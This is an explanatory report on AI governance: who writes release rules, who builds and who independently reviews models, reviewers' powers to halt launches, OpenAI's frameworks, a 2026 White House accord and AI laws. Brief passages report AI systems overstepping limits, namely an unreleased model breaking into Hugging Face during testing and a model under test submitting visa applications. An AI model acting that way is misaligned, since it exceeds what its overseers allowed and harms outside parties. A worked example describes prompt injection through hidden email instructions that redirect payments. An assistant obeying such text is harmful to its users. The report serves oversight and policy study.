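# Separating AI policy, development and independent review, and giving reviewers the power to pause deployment

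## The three jobs and the ways a release can be stopped

In AI governance, separation of duties means having different people write the rules for an AI system, build it and check it. Policy-setting is deciding what rules a system must meet, including the level of risk above which nobody may release it. Development covers building, training and shipping the system. Independent review means that people who neither built the system nor answer to those who did check it, or check how a company manages its risks. Most of the argument is about how separate these people must be, and whether the reviewer should be able to stop a release or only comment on it.

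### One release, from rule to launch

A hypothetical company is preparing an assistant that reads customers' email, books their travel and pays their invoices. Such a product can be attacked through prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in an email and the assistant may follow them as if the customer had typed them. In January the company's board approves a rule that an assistant with access to money may not ship if hidden instructions get it to pay the wrong person in more than 1 of every 1,000 attempts. This is policy-setting, and January is a good time to do it because nobody has a launch date to protect yet.

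Development runs until September. The product owner, the manager responsible for the product's launch and success, has promised to have the assistant ready for a conference on the 20th, where the chief executive will demonstrate it. On the 6th the review team tries 2,000 attacks, and eight succeed, which is four times the permitted rate. The engineers add a filter. The reviewers have time to try 500 more attacks before the launch meeting, and none succeeds.

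The product owner argues that the assistant has passed, because zero is less than 1 in 1,000. A reviewer replies that 500 attempts without a success prove little. After *n* independent attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which here is 6 in 1,000. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, and it would not finish them until after the conference. The board never specified how many attempts a pass requires, so someone at the launch meeting will have to decide.

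### Where the reviewer sits

If the lead reviewer reports to the product owner, the doubt about the 500 attempts goes to the person who made the commitment to the conference and who also appraises the reviewer's work. The doubt may go no further, even if nobody suppresses it, because it would be true to write in the launch memo that no attack succeeded after the fix. The arrangement does have advantages. Reviewers inside the product team see every build, know which parts worry the engineers, and can get a filter written in days.

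If the reviewer reports to a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, the product owner can no longer settle the matter alone. When the two executives disagree, the decision goes to the first person above both of them. In the invented company, that is the chief executive, who is due on stage on the 20th and also wants the launch.

A reviewer who reports to the board can go past the chief executive, and directors can replace a chief executive who ignores them. But non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on executives for information, which is why Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, argues that they need an independent ally inside the company. If the board next meets in October, reporting to it also won't stop a September launch unless somebody can hold the release until then.

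### The three lines model

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wanted AI companies to adopt the three lines model, which is already routine in banking. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the familiar version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line makes the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line supports, monitors and challenges that work. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board on whether the controls work. Outside firms can provide additional assurance.

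On Schuett's sample organisation chart for an AI company, the research and product teams form the first line. Responsibility for risk runs from project leaders up to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer, and Schuett advises against splitting it between top executives, because that dilutes it. The second line is the legal and compliance team and a risk management team led by a chief risk officer. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive but also has a reporting line to the board's risk committee. The third line is internal audit, led by a chief audit executive who reports to the board's audit committee.

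Schuett counts lawyers as first line if they are responsible for ensuring compliance, and as second line if they only write opinions and have no power of decision. By that test, a reviewer who can refuse a release is hard to place, because the second line usually challenges the people who run the product but leaves the decision to them.

The three lines divide the work differently from the three jobs. Development is first-line work. Policy-setting has no line of its own, since risk staff can draft the rules and the board or the top executives approve them. Independent review is split between two lines, and one of them, the risk team that challenges developers from day to day, is still part of management. The people who ran the 500 attacks would probably work on that team.

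The model is popular, but its effects are less well documented. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. In 2021, 88% of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said the same. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and in 2023 saw no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI labs had adopted it, although the big companies seemed to have internal audit teams. Critics complain that risk teams are too close to the profit-makers and often lack the skill to challenge them. Others argue that when several teams share responsibility, nobody is really responsible. Schuett thinks the result depends mostly on how a company sets the model up. That may well be right, but it makes the model hard to test, because any failure can be blamed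 on a bad set-up.

### Internal audit and pre-release testing

The phrase "internal audit" has two meanings. Loosely, it covers any audit a company carries out on itself, so the 500 attacks would count. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) explains that in corporate governance it refers to a specific team that evaluates how well the company manages its risks and reports its findings to the board. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes auditing an AI system from auditing the internal controls of the organisation that provides it.

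A tester asks how often hidden instructions succeed, while an internal auditor asks why the re-test stopped at 500 attempts, who chose that number, how the team picked its attacks, and whether the people who judged the result stood to lose from a delay. Schuett draws this distinction at board level, where the chief risk officer tells directors how large the risk is and the chief audit executive tells them how far to trust that report.

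Neither job can replace the other. Careful testing doesn't help if the people deciding on the launch misread the results, and an auditor who discovers that mistake after the launch is too late to prevent the release. People in other industries often think internal auditors arrive too late or team up with the managers they should be watching. Schuett's argument for having them anyway relies on safety frameworks, the published rules in which developers link a model's capabilities to the safeguards they must first have in place. Some developers have promised in these documents to pause if their safeguards fall short. A pause would be extremely costly, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. An auditor who sits in on the meetings, interviews people and reads the documents has some chance of noticing if that incentive has skewed their judgment.

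### NIST's guidance on separate teams

The best-known US government guidance on this subject is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. In it, NIST calls it best practice to keep the people who build and use models separate from the people who verify and validate them. The framework is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but none of these topics concerns this separation.

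In a companion playbook, NIST suggests that organisations put development and testing under separate management. This goes beyond having two teams, which can share a boss. NIST describes organisations whose testers report through the risk function or directly to executives, and gives groupthink and sunk costs as reasons for the separation. People who have spent a year on a product find it hard to see that it isn't ready. NIST also notes that some industries go further and hold separate teams accountable for development, risk management and audit.

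A firm of twelve people can't do that, and NIST accepts this. For small organisations, it suggests a culture of effective challenge instead, in which experts with the authority and stature to get a decision changed question the important choices in design and implementation. That may also be hard at the twelve-person firm, where the only person with the stature to move the launch may be the founder who set the date. Bank supervisors use the same term, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026 still calls for challengers to be independent enough to stay objective, a condition that NIST's wording leaves out.

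### What a reviewer's independence consists of

An outsider can check several things to judge whether a reviewer is independent, starting with who hires the reviewer, who sets the pay and who can end the job. The reporting line usually shows this, but not always completely. A reviewer in the risk department whose bonus depends on the year's launches has a stake in the 20 September launch, regardless of the reporting line. Outside firms aren't subject to staff appraisals, but their client still decides whether to hire them again. Some scholars therefore distinguish internal from external auditors by whether a contract exists. Schuett notes this usage but does not adopt it.

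The reviewers' budget should be checked separately, because whoever controls their time, staff and computing power controls how thoroughly they can test. In the invented company, the reviewers stopped at 500 attempts because they ran out of time, but a shortage of staff or computing power could as easily have stopped them. NIST describes organisations that give one designated officer both the authority and the staff and money to look after the performance of their AI systems.

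Review also depends on access, because a reviewer who sees only the finished assistant cannot tell whether the engineers tuned the filter to the attacks used in the test. One criticism that Schuett collects is that risk teams may not realise they see only what the product teams choose to show them. Outside reviewers are at a greater disadvantage because they lack context, companies hesitate to show them sensitive research, and their audits typically capture a single point in time.

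The remaining check is a route of appeal, which gives reviewers someone to turn to when their manager says no. NIST recommends that organisations define ways to raise concerns inside and outside the company and protect whistleblowers. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for people who fear retaliation, because it is not part of management.

A reviewer can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. An engineer who sees everything may depend on the product owner for their job, while an outside laboratory with no such dependence may see very little. The right degree of independence presumably depends on the purpose of the review. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, advises organisations to match the independence of an assessment to its goal (CDT, 2025). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, tells its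 examiners that AI uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation (OCC, 2026).

### The ladder of powers

A reviewer can be fully independent and still have no power to stop anything. The powers a company might grant range from writing a memo to shutting down a training run, and at each level someone can override the reviewer by going ahead despite the objection.

| Power | What it means for the invented assistant | Who can override the reviewer |
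|---|---|---|
| Advice | The reviewer writes that 500 attempts are too few | The product owner, by launching anyway |
| Escalation | The reviewer takes the objection to someone more senior | That senior person, by siding with the product owner or by not replying in time |
| Release gate | The assistant cannot ship until a named person or body approves it | The named approver, who may sign despite the objection |
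| Veto | The reviewer refuses, and the product owner cannot overrule the refusal | The board, or a top executive if the rules allow it |
| Withdrawal of a live system | The reviewer orders the assistant offline after launch | The chief executive or the board, and in practice anyone who controls the servers and declines to act |
| Suspension of training | The reviewer stops work on the next model | The chief executive or the board |

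The largest step is from escalation to the release gate, because it changes what happens when nobody acts. If a reviewer has only escalated, and the chief executive is travelling and doesn't read the message, the assistant launches on the 20th. With a gate, the assistant doesn't launch until the approver signs off. A gate is only as strict as its approver, however, and a company can give that role to the product owner. NIST recommends policies for approving, conditionally approving and disapproving deployments, which amounts to a gate, but it doesn't require that the reviewer be the approver.

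The board can still get around a veto by raising the permitted rate to 1 in 100 or appointing a more agreeable reviewer. But the product owner cannot do either at a launch meeting, and whoever does must act openly and take responsibility for the result.

Withdrawing a live system is harder than delaying its release. Customers rely on the assistant, so their invoices go unpaid while it is off, and the company loses revenue it has already booked. Withdrawal also works only while the company controls every copy. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run the model and nobody can take it back, as Schuett observes. NIST recommends that organisations make it easier to retire a system early when its risks exceed what they can reasonably mitigate. It also suggests recording whether the person who receives a complaint has the authority to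 modify, limit or stop the system's use.

Suspending training acts at an earlier stage than a gate at public release. Such a gate has no effect on internal deployment, in which engineers may use a new model for their own work long before anyone applies to launch it. NIST holds that when a system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm already under way or a danger of catastrophe, both development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage those risks. NIST does not say in that passage who should give the order.

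Two questions remain for the evidence. The first is whether a reviewer who answers to the product owner can check the product properly, or whether the reporting line changes what the reviewer looks for and writes down. The Federal Reserve now tells banks that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on organisational structure, so the answer is not obvious. The second is what powers a reviewer needs to keep a release halted when the launch date is public and the chief executive wants to keep that date.

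## What AI companies' published rules say about who decides

Developers of the most advanced models have written down, in varying detail, who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's rules deserve close attention because they cover each step from test result to launch and two US states have since negotiated conditions on who can stop a launch.

The main text is the second version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with newer laws in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May 2026, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The states' conditions date from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business.

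| Question | OpenAI's written answer |
|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The chief executive or a delegate approves changes to the Preparedness Framework; the legal department runs updates to the governance framework |
| Who tests? | OpenAI, with outside evaluators where it thinks a launch warrants them and they are available |
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders |
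| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can override? | The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
| Do the rules cover internal deployment? | Partly: they cover significant new agents and the most dangerous models |

These rules apply to a narrow class of risks. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The harm done by the invented email assistant, which sometimes pays the wrong person, would fall far below that threshold. The Safety Advisory Group might review the assistant if it were a big enough advance, but it would be checking whether the assistant could help somebody build a weapon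 or attack a power grid. The argument about the 500 attempts would have to go through some other process.

### From a test result to a launch

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each of the three areas. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. It needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing the model.

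The process begins with automated tests, whose warning levels OpenAI sets in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outsiders.

The group also gets a Safeguards Report for a model that has crossed a threshold. The report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones. OpenAI wants its recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while dealing with the risk.

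The decision belongs to OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, and the group's place on the ladder of powers is advisory. Leadership can accept the remaining risk and launch. It can also decide without hearing from the group, which under the rules has no ability to "filibuster". A reviewer in the group who wants another 2,500 attempts can ask for them but can't hold up the launch to get them.

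Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve for one year and Leadership may reappoint them, so a member who objects to a launch may later need the same executive's support to stay in the group. This arrangement fails most of the checks of independence that an outsider could make from an organisation chart. That doesn't prove that members hold back, and having one identifiable person answer for each launch has some merit.

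The group has a few powers of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case. The second power could matter a lot, because once the group rules that a product is covered, someone has to write a Capabilities Report, and the chief executive can't later claim that nobody raised the question.

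OpenAI's framework doesn't specify who the testers report to. The company partly clarified this in August 2026, when it disputed a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. A spokesperson said in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. That puts the testers outside the product owner's reporting line, as NIST recommends, although the chief executive still makes the final decision.

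OpenAI's framework also gives employees a small check. They can ask the company for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. An engineer who saw that the company had launched a model against the group's advice could then raise that specific decision through its policy on reporting concerns.

### What the board's committee can stop

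OpenAI's board, which has a Safety and Security Committee, is above the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was a member of the committee until September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said at the time that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would keep getting regular reports on later models.

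The committee's role in the April 2025 framework is fairly passive. It has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports from Leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action. A launch therefore goes ahead unless directors find out about a problem, agree that it is serious and act in time.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, on conditions, not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but also a stated public mission. Delaware's attorney general was involved because OpenAI's parent is a Delaware nonprofit, and the attorney general there represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's was involved because the state supervises charitable assets held there.

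According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the conditions let the committee require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power to halt a release that meets the thresholds is valuable because the committee doesn't have to argue about whether a test technically counts as a pass. In the invented company, a committee with this power could have accepted that zero failures in 500 attempts met the board's rule and still refused the launch.

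The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI goes further in one respect, by requiring the nonprofit and the new corporation to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. Whether a launch must wait for the committee's approval depends on that contract. An approval right would normally require this, but the memorandum also describes the right as consistent with practice before the restructuring, when the framework in force provided for review and possible reversal. OpenAI must send the contract to the Attorney General, but the memorandum does not require the company to publish it.

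California can enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it alone. OpenAI must also give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. That gives the state time to object, but the memorandum includes no express right to refuse the change.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit, whose board appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. At the time of the restructuring, the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, and within a year at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. This still leaves little separation between the nonprofit's board and the board it oversees. The states tried to compensate by requiring the corporation's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore shareholders'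 financial interests.

Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from campaigners who had urged the states to block the deal, called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still objected to the restructuring itself. Both may be right, since Weissman was judging the nonprofit's past conduct and the campaigners were judging the new text. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a board has never overruled management because it hasn't needed to or because it never would.

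Reviewers with the power to halt need to know when to use it. Under the California Attorney General's terms, the committee's chair may attend all the corporation's board and committee meetings and receives whatever safety information its directors receive. If executives don't tell the directors something, the chair won't learn it this way either. The committee would then have to use its separate right to demand reports, which requires knowing what to ask for.

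The committee gained some expertise of this kind in September 2026, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify, which seems a fair standard for the committee too.

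### Internal deployment and training

Both attorneys general wrote about halting a "release". They did not expressly mention withdrawing a model that customers already use, restricting one that only OpenAI's staff use, or suspending a training run. The committee's remit includes model development, so its approval right may extend to these actions, but a chief executive could plausibly argue that it does not.

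The Preparedness Framework applies to some systems before release, including significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they represent a substantial increase in what AI can do. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate.

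The newer governance framework has narrower coverage. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", and the internal cases concern the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. When an engineer uses an unreleased model to write code, one set of rules, both, or neither might therefore apply, depending on how capable the model is and which risk is at issue.

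In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had concluded that its coming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 1 September 2026, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold.

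OpenAI now wants to do some of the checking earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The long-term goal is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* divided OpenAI's precautions into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

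Documentation before training would close a gap that a launch review can't. It would also raise the question of who reads the documents and can stop the run. If the process followed the April 2025 pattern, the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation and the chief executive would decide, this time while expensive computing power sat idle.

### Who can change the rules

In the invented company, the board set the permitted failure rate in January, and the product owner could not change it in September. OpenAI separates these powers less strictly. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI handles through its standard decision process. The chief executive makes the decision in that process, so the same person approves the rules, appoints the reviewers, controls the money for safeguards and decides whether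 to launch. The board can reverse both amendments and releases.

The governance framework divides the work among more people. Several officers may propose a change, including the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and the heads of preparedness and of safety systems, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its approval. It publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. Outsiders may therefore learn of a weaker rule several weeks after it took effect, and possibly after a launch that depended on it.

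OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It reasons that withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people once that capability is freely available elsewhere. Before making the change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These limits are sensible, but the people waiting to launch the model also judge whether OpenAI has met them. A reviewer outside management would be most useful here, but the framework doesn't require one.

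### How other companies' frameworks compare

Anthropic gave more of the decision to a named safety official. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy as of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together determined whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. If they chose to deploy, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Neither the board nor the Trust had to approve the launch, but the board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Trust. On paper, this separated policy-setting from the release decision more clearly than OpenAI's rules did. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, so the 2025 text shows how a company can divide these jobs but may not describe who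 holds them at Anthropic now.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), then all at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion, with quotations from its framework and reasons for the score.

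The twelve companies scored low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

That gap was widest for governance, which covers decision-making, people who challenge decisions, audit and board oversight. The median score for governance was 20%, but a combination of the best parts of each company's rules would have scored 75%. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17% and the combination would have scored 39%. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for measuring the risks of frontier AI are still being developed. If so, companies cannot easily blame the gaps in their governance on a lack of knowledge.

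Two results bear directly on independent review. The median company's framework scored 0% on having a dedicated executive risk officer, who heads the second line in Schuett's organisation chart. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, the third line in the chart.

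Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto. Several measured their risk relative to competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. The researchers concluded that the frameworks might be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

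These percentages are based on what companies have written down, so a company can earn points for a risk officer whom everyone ignores and get none for a careful review that it never wrote up. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, that they scored whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that the scoring involved judgement. Their criteria also came from an earlier proposal led by co-author Siméon Campos, so a low score partly means that a company organises risk management differently from how SaferAI would.

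OpenAI's case shows why the texts need to be read as well as scored. Its framework deserves credit for stating clearly who makes the final decision, but that person is the chief executive. The committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would permit appears in the agreements with the attorneys general, not in the April 2025 framework, so someone who compared only the frameworks would miss it.

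### A proposal for internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company follows its written rules. Schuett argued that frontier developers should have an internal audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

Audits can examine three levels. A model-level audit examines the AI itself, for example whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it actually behaves. A system-level audit examines what surrounds the AI, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of model weights. A governance-level audit examines how decisions are made, including who sits on the safety committees, how release gates work, how staff escalate concerns and who can override whom.

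Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most direct evidence of danger, but also as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. These audits need scarce specialists, can delay releases and may be infeasible for unreleased models that change rapidly. Governance-level audits are cheaper, cause little delay and stay valid longer, because committees change less often than models. The ratings draw on auditing standards and existing literature, so an audit team at an AI company might in practice find governance harder to examine than the ratings suggest, particularly if important decisions are made in private conversations.

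A governance auditor at OpenAI could list the past year's launches and check whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the Safeguards Report before the chief executive decided. The auditor could also count the times Leadership acted without the group or against its advice, and check whether the board's committee heard about those cases in time to halt the release. An auditor with access to the minutes could easily answer these questions, which are almost impossible to answer without them.

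It is harder to decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days. At that rate, there would be about three major releases between annual audit reports. Quarterly or continuous audits would catch problems sooner, but they would take time from the development and safety staff who prepare models for release. Another option is a short, urgent review when something changes.

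A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees are easier to trust with secrets, but people outside the company may doubt their independence. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. The company could protect sensitive material by giving auditors different levels of access, having them inspect it in a secure room, or limiting how long they can see it. More technical access improves audits but also gives thieves more people to target.

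The chief audit executive would propose a plan and the board would approve it, so the product owner would not choose what gets audited. An auditor may still struggle to stay independent where a founder dominates the company, a concern that Schuett raises and Gomez and colleagues repeat. Gomez and colleagues also envisage using model-level audits to gate releases. This creates a tension, because an auditor who signs off a launch has helped to make the decision, and somebody else would then have to audit it.

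## What laws, the White House accord and outside reviewers add

A company that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite it. Outside rules could limit that freedom by requiring the company to separate the people who check its models from those who build them, or to stop a release that fails a check. Most US rules that apply to frontier developers require little of either and mainly make companies publish what they do. European rules require more separation. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI with unusual access, but they have no say over launches.

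### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models. The company signatories were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

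The two-page document, which sets out the four layers of controls and audits, goes by two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) and the accounting firm EY's guide for directors call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it on the day of the signing.

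| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Nearest part of the three lines model | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | First line | None specified |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Internal audit, without a stated reporting line to the board | None specified |
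| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Outside assurance | None specified |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | The board's risk or audit committee | Can insist on a fix |

The internal team is the hardest to place. Checking whether controls work is a job for internal audit, and the wording on the board committee mentions internal auditors. But the accord only tells companies to "empower" the team, not to make it independent of management, so a company could staff it from the product group. The team also has to see that problems get fixed, and if its members direct the repairs, they will be checking their own work.

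The accord has no clear equivalent of the second line, the risk staff who challenge the product team before a launch. It also omits the most important part of policy-setting here, a level of risk above which a model may not ship, and doesn't name anyone to choose that level. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

None of the four layers has the authority to stop a release. The board committee comes closest, since a determined committee could treat a delay as part of fixing a problem. A company's own rules may give the committee more power, as OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general do. Without such rules, a committee would have only the authority the rest of the board gives it.

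### Deadlines without penalties

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the government task force that oversees it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the timetable the White House published that evening. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

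The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they need to have standards to audit against. The timetable sets no deadline for finishing the audits. In the invented company, an external auditor might well have noticed that 500 attempts were too few, but might not have reported it until November, after the September launch. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover.

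A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that the companies would police each other because their businesses are at stake. Rivals have a reason to expose one another's lapses, but they can't see one another's reviews, so they would mostly learn of a lapse when the public did.

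The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has mostly dealt with past events. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces its first action to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. By mid-October the task force was telling companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such reports can help the next reviewer, but they come too late to affect the release that caused the incident.

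Outside experts disagreed about the voluntary approach. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord aims to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted the wisdom of relying so heavily on self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start and that more could follow. The text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

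How much the accord adds depends on the company. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to. Yet most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had nothing on internal audit, so a working internal team could be a real change at some firms. The accord's effect would be easier to judge if the companies had also agreed to publish their auditors' findings.

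### What the laws require

AI laws impose three kinds of duty that are easily confused. A duty to publish requires a company to describe its rules or report its incidents. A duty to separate determines who may do the checking, and a duty to halt forbids a release or ends a use. A law can set strict publication requirements and still leave the product owner in charge of the launch.

| Rule | Publish or report | Separate | Halt |
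|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Send the safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office | The executive who monitors risk should not run research or product development | Do not proceed if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | No set structure | Only what the company writes into its own framework |
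| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No set structure | No general ban on risky releases |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California and New York | Independent audit every year from 2028 | The audit is not a release gate |
| US rules for agencies' own AI | Publish an inventory of uses and summaries of waivers | A reviewer who did not help to develop the system | Stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards |

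### The European code

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning harm on a scale that could affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

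Its safety and security chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The executives who run research and product development own the risk. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work. A board committee or similar body oversees the whole process, and someone such as a head of internal audit gives assurance that the process works. This is close to Schuett's organisation chart for an AI company.

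Under the code, a company meets this duty if it follows that template, which bars the executive who monitors the risk from also running the business activities that produce it. In the invented company, the lead reviewer would report to somebody other than the product owner's boss, but the chief executive could still settle the argument in favour of the conference. The code also calls for companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which would have helped the team that ran out of time at 500 attempts.

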